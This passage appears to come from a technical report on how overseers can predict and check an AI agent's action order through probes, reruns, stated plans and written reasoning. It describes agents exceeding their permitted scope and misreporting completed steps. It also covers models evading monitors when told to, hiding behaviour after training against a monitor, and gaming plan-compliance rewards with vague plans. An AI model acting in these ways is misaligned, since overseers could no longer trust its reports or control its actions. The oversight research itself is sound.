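An overseer could therefore often tell which box the agent would push next, but could rarely change the choice by editing the same activations. The network's choice may depend on something that is only correlated with what the probe reads. The edit may also have been too narrow, since it changed the memory at only one square. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that contradictory information at other squares weakened their edits.

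The probe's F1 of 74.2% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a simple rule such as "the agent pushes the nearest box". If the rule scored almost as well, the probe might be detecting positions on the board rather than a decision. The probe also predicts only the next box, so an overseer who wanted the full order would need another probe for each later box.

### Where the network stores sooner and later moves

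A year later, much of the same team found that the plan could be read without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each of the network's 96 channels. A layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and each channel holds one of them for the whole board. In a "box down" channel, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box down from there.

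Twenty channels hold future pushes of boxes, ten hold future moves of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the solve rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

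Editing the box-movement channels made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases, slightly above the best-case figure for the earlier box probe. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2% for channel editing and 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

#### Two time ranges

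Thirteen of the box channels are short-term and predict pushes up to about ten steps ahead, while seven are long-term and predict pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Each direction has at least one channel of each kind.

This division matters when two boxes cross the same square. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square, and later push another box down from it. The long-term "down" channel is active there well before the first push. The short-term "down" channel stays inactive because the active short-term "right" channel suppresses it. After the first push, the suppression ends and the long-term "down" channel passes its signal to the short-term one. Anyone who reads both kinds of channel before the first push can tell which push comes first.

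The mechanism orders pushes only coarsely, though. It doesn't rank two pushes that are both more than ten steps away, or two pushes on different squares that are both close. In the cloud task, where a full run takes five actions, a division at ten steps would put every action in the short-term group. The eight next-action channels are almost perfectly accurate, but only for the next move.

#### How an open choice closes

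The network builds its routes with small sets of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. At each tick, a kernel copies activity from one square to its neighbour, extending the route by about a square. Some kernels extend routes forward from boxes, and others extend them backward from targets. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along a failed route until it disappears and another can replace it.

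In one test level, a box has to go both down and right to reach its target, in either order. At the first tick, both routes are almost equally active. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the slightly stronger route eliminates the other over the next two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

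The weights break the tie by favoring down over right. The level doesn't require going down first, so this is a habit, and in this case the researchers could trace it to particular weights. An overseer who read the channels at the first tick would also have learned that the other order was possible, which a log of the agent's runs might never show. A probe that outputs a single direction for each square would have missed that possibility.

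These findings all concern one box. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same two groups of channels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the separation of sooner from later moves isn't specific to one training run. But the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save walking. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network switches boxes, and the order of the boxes is among the parts of the plan they understand least.

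### The best accuracy any probe can reach

When a probe predicts an order badly, the agent may not have decided yet, or the probe may have missed a decision the agent has already made. A simple bound helps distinguish these two cases.

Take a saved state in which the agent has done neither *i* nor *j* but will do both. The saved state must include everything that affects its later choices, such as its memory or the conversation so far. Resume the run from there many times, and let *p* be the probability that *i* comes before *j*. The activations at the moment of saving are identical in every repeat, so the probe can't tell the repeats apart. Say that it guesses "*i* first" with probability *q*, which is 0 or 1 for an ordinary probe. The later random choices don't depend on its guess, so

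accuracy = *q* · *p* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *p*)

This is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so **no probe can predict the order with accuracy above max(*p*, 1 − *p*)**. The same limit applies to a larger network or a human expert guessing at that moment. Over a set of states, the limit is the average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

After V, the policy from the model-checking example chooses W with probability 0.6 and S with probability 0.4. If neither call fails, no probe can predict the order of W and S at that point with more than 60% accuracy. W comes before A in 70% of runs, so the ceiling for that pair is 70%. If the agent does S next, the probability that W precedes A falls to 0.25 and the ceiling rises to 75%. The plan fixes the order of V and R, so the ceiling for that pair is 100% from the start, but the overseer can predict their order from the plan without a probe.

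To use the bound, the overseer estimates *p* for each saved state by rerunning the agent from it, then compares three numbers. These examples are invented:

| Saved states | Best constant guess | Ceiling | Probe | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 0.5 in all | 50% | 50% | 50% | the agent hasn't decided |
| *p* = 0.95 in half, 0.05 in half | 50% | 95% | 55% | the probe misses an order that is nearly settled |
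| *p* = 0.95 in half, 0.05 in half | 50% | 95% | 93% | the probe reads the order |
| *p* = 0.99 in all | 99% | 99% | 99% | the probe may only have learned the habit |

The overseer has to calculate the ceiling separately for each state. In the second and third rows together, W comes first in half of all runs, so pooling them would put the ceiling at 50% and make a bad probe look acceptable. With few reruns, the estimated ceiling tends to be too high. If *p* is 0.5, the more common order makes up about 62% of ten reruns on average, so even a perfect probe seems to fall short.

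#### Decided by the state but not yet computed

Chance can't explain why the timetable probes perform poorly in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action and the game has no randomness, so every rerun from the same state is identical. Each *p* is therefore 0 or 1, and the ceiling on probe accuracy is 100%.

The two remaining explanations are that the order is in the memory in a form a linear probe can't read, or that the network hasn't worked it out yet. The second applies in the level with two equal routes, where the outcome is certain from the first tick but the network needs more ticks to reach it. Reruns alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If the same kind of probe does much better a few ticks later, while the board hasn't changed, the second is more likely.

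### Running the agent ahead in a simulator

Reruns can also predict an agent's actions without a probe. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made an early comparison of the two approaches in Sokoban. They trained four agents and used a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions. A prediction counted only if all five actions were correct and in the right order. The network always received the current board and action, and in the tests below it also received the agent's internal state.

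| Agent | How it chooses actions | Internal state given to the predictor | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | a hand-designed search in a learned model of the game | the sequence it explored most | rose from 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | a learned search in a learned model | all the sequences it explored | a gain similar to MuZero's |
| DRC | no explicit search | its memory at each tick | a moderate gain |
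| IMPALA | no search and no sign of planning | its last convolutional layer | a moderate gain |

MuZero's plan is a sequence of actions, so it includes their order. Predictions from the DRC's activations beat predictions from the board by much less here than in the later probing studies, partly because the predictor was powerful enough to work out a good deal from the board alone. IMPALA's activations also improved predictions, although IMPALA doesn't seem to plan, so a gain of this size doesn't prove that the activations contain a plan. They may just describe the board in a more convenient form.

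Chung and colleagues then trained a model of the game and ran the DRC and IMPALA agents in it for five steps. With an accurate model, predictions based on these simulated runs were more accurate than even those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. They also made the models worse in three ways, for example by using a much smaller network or randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves. Accuracy generally fell further for the simulated runs than for the explicit plans. In a faulty simulation, an agent meets situations it never saw in training and may behave in ways it never would in the real game.

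If an agent chooses its action order at random, a single simulated run is a poor forecast of the real one. Each run independently puts W first with probability *p*, so the two agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 52% for *p* = 0.6. Predicting the majority order from many simulated runs raises the accuracy to nearly 60%, the highest possible. An overseer of a cloud agent could run these simulations in a copy of the account, provided that the copy behaves like the original and the agent's actions there can't affect anything outside it.

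### Language models and tool calls

Language models also prepare some of their output in advance. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cites studies that found predictions of later tokens inside language models, in tasks such as writing poetry and stacking blocks. In the poetry study, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhymes active before it began the line that would end with one of them, so it was preparing about one line ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such explanations hold only for the prompts examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

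A line of verse is short compared with the text that can separate a tool-using agent's actions. Between V and the second action after it, the agent may write dozens of tokens for each call and read the tools' results. Those results can change its choice, and each sampled token adds randomness, so the highest achievable accuracy in predicting a distant pair of actions may be low even if the model has a preference.

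The Sokoban methods still suggest how to test a probe for the order of W and S:

1. Save many runs just after V, with different instructions and account names, and rerun each one to estimate *p*.
2. Train the probe on the activations from some of the saved states and test it on the rest.
3. Give a separate text classifier the same conversations. If the instructions mention the subnet before the security group, the probe may be reading the user's list and not the agent's decision.
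4. Change the activations towards "W first" and measure whether *p* rises by more than it does after a random change of equal size.

The overseer must be able to read the model's activations for the probe and change them for the last step. Developers who use a closed model through an API normally can't do either. They can compare the agent's written reasoning with its actions, but that reasoning may not match what the network computes.

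### What a probe can miss

A probe can detect only the kinds of action it was trained to detect. If the labels for the cloud agent are W, S, A and R, the probe cannot output X, the wipe of the firewall rules, and will assign one of the four permitted actions to an agent that is about to do X. Training a probe to detect "something else" requires examples, which may not exist for the actions that worry the overseer most.

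The network may also not represent the relevant fact. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The internal states of the DRC and IMPALA didn't improve this prediction. The colour had no effect on reward, so the agents gained little by tracking it. A rule that matters to the overseer but doesn't affect the agent's reward may likewise be missing from the activations.

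The networks in these studies are also tiny by current standards. The DRC in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study has 1.29 million weights, and its memory matches the board square by square, so researchers know exactly where to look for a plan. A language model's activations have no such layout, with no position reserved for an object such as a subnet. Taufeeque and colleagues also found future box directions in a ResNet, a network without a memory, with an F1 of 84.5%. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another game, Mini PacMan, but leave open whether agents with a generic design learn to plan in generic environments.

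Even a correct reading can go out of date, because the agent may change its plan. In one level from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent had two equally good paths. It went right for three steps, came back, and went left. When the researchers strengthened one path in the network's memory on the first step, the agent kept to that path. On an almost empty board, they used the box-direction probe to steer the agent for four steps. As soon as they stopped, the agent replaced the imposed plan with a shorter one.

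Extra computing time can also change the order. In another level, the agent normally started by pushing box C part of the way and then dealt with boxes A and B. When it was forced to wait six steps first, it started with B, then went back for A, C and D. It solved the level both times. An overseer who read the agent's intended order in one condition would have predicted the wrong order in the other.

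The agent's behavior gives some warning of when its plan is unreliable. At the start of difficult levels, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, and giving it six steps to wait first eliminates about three quarters of these circles. When a circle begins, the box-direction probe has an average F1 of only 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments in other levels, and the score then improves faster than usual. An overseer who sees an agent stall like this should wait and reread the activations before relying on a predicted order.

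## Comparing an agent's stated plan with its actions

Many language model agents write down what they intend to do before they act, which is useful because few overseers can read a model's activations. This stated plan may be a numbered task list or a dependency graph, which links each step to the steps it has to wait for. An overseer can compare the agent's actions with this plan even when nobody else has written one for the task. However, the plan may fix more of the order than the task requires, and it comes from the same policy the overseer is trying to check.

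### From a numbered list to a partial-order plan

Suppose the cloud agent writes this list:

1. Create the network.
2. Create the subnet.
3. Create the security group.
4. Authorise the group.
5. Run the server.

The agent then does V, S, A, W, R. A line-by-line comparison with its plan shows a departure at the second action, because the agent creates the security group (S) when the subnet (W) is next on the list. Yet VSAWR is one of the three correct orders. A numbered list has to put its steps in some order, so the numbers don't show whether W has to come before S.

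The overseer can turn the list into a partial-order plan before the run starts:

1. Match each line to the tool calls that would carry it out. Split lines that contain several actions, and set aside lines such as "work carefully" that match no call.
2. For each pair of actions, ask the agent whether one has to finish before the other starts, and what would go wrong otherwise.
3. Draw the answers as a graph, and ask again if they form a cycle.
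4. Add constraints from other sources, such as the identifiers that each call needs and the company's written rules.
5. Save the result where the agent can't edit it, and check each action against the frontier.

Five actions make ten pairs. Correct answers would order eight of them and leave two unordered (W and S, W and A), so the run VSAWR would pass.

The agent's answers may be wrong, though. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on such questions, asking whether one step of a recipe has to come before or after another. The models had trouble, and the best F1 score without worked examples was 0.59. They claimed too many dependencies, perhaps because they relied on the recipe's order, and they gave inconsistent answers about the same pair of steps. Newer models may do better. The overseer can reduce both problems by shuffling the list before asking and putting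 each question in two ways, such as "Must W come before S?" and "Could S come first?"

A missing dependency is especially dangerous when an agent's actions are checked against its own stated plan, because the check then allows more action orders. If the agent left out "A before R", it could start an unprotected server without departing from its plan. Someone other than the agent therefore has to supply the constraints that matter for safety.

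### How often agents keep to a plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out, with nothing to enforce it. A program matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as kept if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. These are the shares of runs that kept the plan, averaged over three repetitions:

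| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

On ALFWorld, the agents kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. Part of that drop occurs because a plan counts as kept only if every step is done in its place. An agent with an 80% chance of doing each step in its place would keep 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans.

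The test also counts a harmless reordering as a broken plan. In one published run, the agent planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second one. It tried to take both pillows from an armchair before going to the sofa, but later had to go back for the second. If it had carried both at once, it would have failed the test even though this would have saved a trip.

People also disagree on these cases: two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35, and the program agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The percentages in the table therefore roughly measure how often agents depart from the literal wording of their plans, and they don't show how often a departure did harm.

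In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) supplied the plan themselves, which let them vary it and observe the effects. They analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, one of the models, Devstral-small, still followed mostly the same phases. A run that matches a plan may therefore reflect the model's training rather than the plan. When they changed the plan to put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first. That may be good practice, because a test that fails before the patch confirms that the bug exists.

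Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved the success rates of all four models, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the conversation grows. On 31 tasks from a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average.

#### A score that misses the difference

Liu and colleagues use three numbers to measure how well a run complies with the plan. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. The order score counts only the first occurrence of each phase. It is the size of the largest group of phases that occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that appear in the plan, the run or both. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three numbers.

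They designed these scores for broad phases. Applied to single actions in the cloud task, with the numbered list as the plan, the scores and Oota and colleagues' test give these results:

| Run | Correct? | Order score | Overall score | Declared order kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V, W, S, A, R | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| V, S, A, W, R | yes | 0.8 | 0.93 | no |
| V, W, S, R, A | no | 0.8 | 0.93 | no |
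| V, W, S, R | no | 0.8 | 0.86 | no |
| V, W, S, A, X, R | no | 1 | 0.94 | yes |

The correct run, VSAWR, gets the same scores as VWSRA, which starts the server before authorising its group. The last run, which wipes the firewall rules just before starting the server, scores higher than both and passes the order test.

### Four kinds of departure

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 763 user reports (11.5%) describe an agent that departed from the expected or agreed course, while 35 (0.5%) describe one that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These are shares of reported failures, not of all runs, and users may notice a departure more easily than a missed chance to adapt.

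To judge a departure, the overseer needs to know which kind it is:

| Departure | Example in the cloud task | Evidence that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless reordering | the agent does S and A before W | each action was in the frontier when it started, and the arguments fit the plan |
| Justified revision | the agent finds a suitable network and drops V | a tool result revealed the network before the agent changed its plan |
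| Omitted step | the agent never does A | no call for A succeeded, and the group has no authorisation |
| Undeclared extra action | the agent does X | the call matches no line of the plan, and the firewall rules changed |

The order of events matters most when an agent revises its plan. The new information should come first, then the revised plan, then the first action that depends on the revision. If the explanation appears only after the action, the agent may have made it up to excuse a mistake. The overseer should also confirm the new information independently and check the revised plan against the safety rules, since the revision may have dropped a constraint. The overseer can also rerun the agent in a test account without the new information. If the agent still makes the same change, that information probably wasn't the reason.

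An evaluator also has to decide which version of the plan to compare with the agent's actions. Oota and colleagues' order test uses the original plan, but they also have a language model judge adherence, and they instruct it to use the revised plan if the agent explicitly replanned. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has a similar judge, which assesses the original plan and any replan separately. This judge treats an omitted step as a failure even if the omission doesn't affect the final result. Under that rule, an agent that silently skips V because the network already exists would fail, but it could pass if it announced the change first.

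When an overseer is checking whether the agent omitted a step, a tick on the agent's own task list is weak evidence that the step was done. The overseer needs to see the result of the call or check the account.

When an agent takes actions that are not in its stated plan, the overseer needs to distinguish those that only inspect the world from those that change it. The test environment in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) has separate tools for the two kinds of action and compares every action with a hidden formal model. Some reads can also do harm, such as reading stored passwords, so the overseer needs a list of sensitive reads.

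One choice can look like several departures from the plan. If the agent uses the template T instead of W, S and A, comparing action names shows one extra action and three omissions, although the agent has only changed its method.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning may show why the agent chose S before W, or whether it intends the security group for a server or another team. It is useful evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what leads to the action.

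Stated decisions can be very reliable over a single step. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play simulated poker and compared each model's stated decision with its move. When the models put the decision in a labelled line, the two disagreed in only 0.7–1.8% of cases. When a program inferred the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent disagreement rose to 22–26%, mainly because the models mentioned several moves before giving their decision.

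The reasoning before the decision was less reliable. In a third of the Claude Haiku 4.5 errors that Wang could interpret, the output contained plausible numbers and the right rule, followed by a decision that contradicted them. An overseer who read only the numbers and the rule would have mispredicted the model's move.

Reasoning can also affect what the agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small agents on log files whose lock status changed during the run. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was locked and 4 where it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked cases. When the researchers swapped in different reasoning, the action tended to follow the new reasoning.

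An agent can reason about a limit and still exceed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go out of bounds, the model considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time but still often exceeded it. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute doesn't know how far the result applies to real systems.

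#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model did or will do. OpenAI tested it by giving a second model only Astra's reasoning, only Astra's actions, or both, and asking it questions about Astra's behavior.

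Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two test environments. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, while those that saw everything generally did worse.

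OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and that it has more control over the reasoning it does write. Forkast, a trade news site, puts Astra's score for this control at 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

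The cause is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct training pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain the increase in control. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), some outside experts worry more about future models, fearing that other companies will extend Astra's design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

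#### Whether to keep reading the reasoning

The main argument for keeping this kind of monitoring is that some intentions don't show in actions. If a model does badly on a test, for example, its actions may not reveal whether it failed on purpose. The same problem arises when the order of actions is open. After V, S and A, the actions fit both a server and a shared group, and a sentence of reasoning could show which one the agent intends before its next call. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI has also said this monitoring helped it reduce misaligned behavior.

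A model's written reasoning may look clean only because the model wrote little, which is a reason not to rely on it. Suppose one run in a hundred is harmful and the reasoning in harmless runs never looks suspicious. If the reasoning reveals 90% of harmful runs, finding nothing suspicious lowers the chance of harm from 1% to about 0.1%. If it reveals only half, the chance falls only to about 0.5%. An explicit statement of harmful intent is a good reason to stop a run in both cases, but its absence is much weaker evidence of safety in the second.

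The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that this monitoring will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year. OpenAI is less definite, but expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehavior if later models decline in the same way. It is exploring alternatives, including activation-based monitoring. For now, an overseer has good reason to read an agent's reasoning, but not to accept it as an excuse for breaking an ordering constraint.

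### What a required format adds

Plans come in many forms. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares four of them for web agents: a sequential list, a requirement checklist, pseudocode and a narrative. An overseer can avoid much of the guesswork by requiring every step to have the same fields. The entry for R might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Action and arguments | run one server in subnet 1 with security group 1 |
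| Must come after | W, which supplies the subnet; A, so that the group is authorised first |
| Complete when | the provider lists the server as running |
| Revisions | none; any change must name the tool result that prompted it |

A reviewer can now see at once whether A is missing from the second field. Wang's results suggest that a labelled field would remove many false mismatches, although they come from poker decisions, which each cover one move rather than the many in a plan.

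Writing a plan in a set format doesn't make the agent follow it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares showing an agent its task state as a text checklist, giving it instructions at every turn, and refusing actions that conflict with the state. The checklist failed for both open-weight models at every task size. In all three versions, a separate program updates a step's status only when it has verifiable proof that the step ran. An overseer could use the same rule to stop an agent from marking steps as done when they aren't.

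Strictly enforcing a plan can limit how many tasks an agent completes. When Oota and colleagues made DeepSeek-V4-Flash carry out a fixed plan without revisions, it completed 56% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48% when nothing enforced the plan. It completed 84% with a method that let it break the task into subgoals and coordinate them.

### Training agents to match their plans

Developers could instead reward agents for doing what they said they would do. An agent can earn that reward by changing its actions to fit the plan, or by writing plans that are hard to break. If the reward is the share of stated constraints that the agent keeps, a plan with no constraints always earns the full reward, and for the cloud task it would permit all 120 orders. If developers also penalise undeclared actions, the agent can write "configure the security group", which covers both the authorisation A and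 the wipe X. If developers rewarded following the exact order of the list, the agent would learn to stick to it even after new information made it wrong.

Training on written reasoning has already caused a similar problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes experiments in which models trained against a monitor stopped mentioning unwanted behavior but continued it. Liu and colleagues recommend using plan compliance as a signal rather than an objective to maximize, though they think it could be used in training that leaves agents free to adapt.

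Other training goals may make the text more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for high mutual information between their reasoning and their output, meaning that each revealed a lot about the other. In three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, this training recovered most or all of what was lost. It also improved the prediction of unsafe behavior in models without that loss.

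Such a goal would not reward vague plans. If an agent chooses W or S first equally often, its plan carries one bit of information about the choice if it always reveals it, and none if it fits both orders equally well. But mutual information can be high even when people can't understand the text, so developers would still need human readers to test the plans. They could also compare plans from before and after training. If the agent now follows more of its plans, but those plans have fewer constraints and broader steps, the score may have risen because the plans leave more out.
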